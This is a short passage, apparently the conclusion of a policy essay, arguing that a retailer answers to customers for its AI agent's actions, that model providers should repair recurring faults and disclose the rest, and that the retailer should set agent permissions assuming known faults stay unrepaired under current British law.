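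The retailer should answer to its customers for everything its agent does. Customers chose to deal with the retailer, can't see which company's part failed, and would wait longer for their money if the two companies had to settle that question first. The provider should have to repair faults that recur across deployers unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the total harm, and tell deployers about the faults that remain. Outside health and safety, British law doesn't yet impose that duty on providers in these terms. Until it does, the retailer should assume that nobody else will repair the model's known faults, and set its agent's permissions accordingly.
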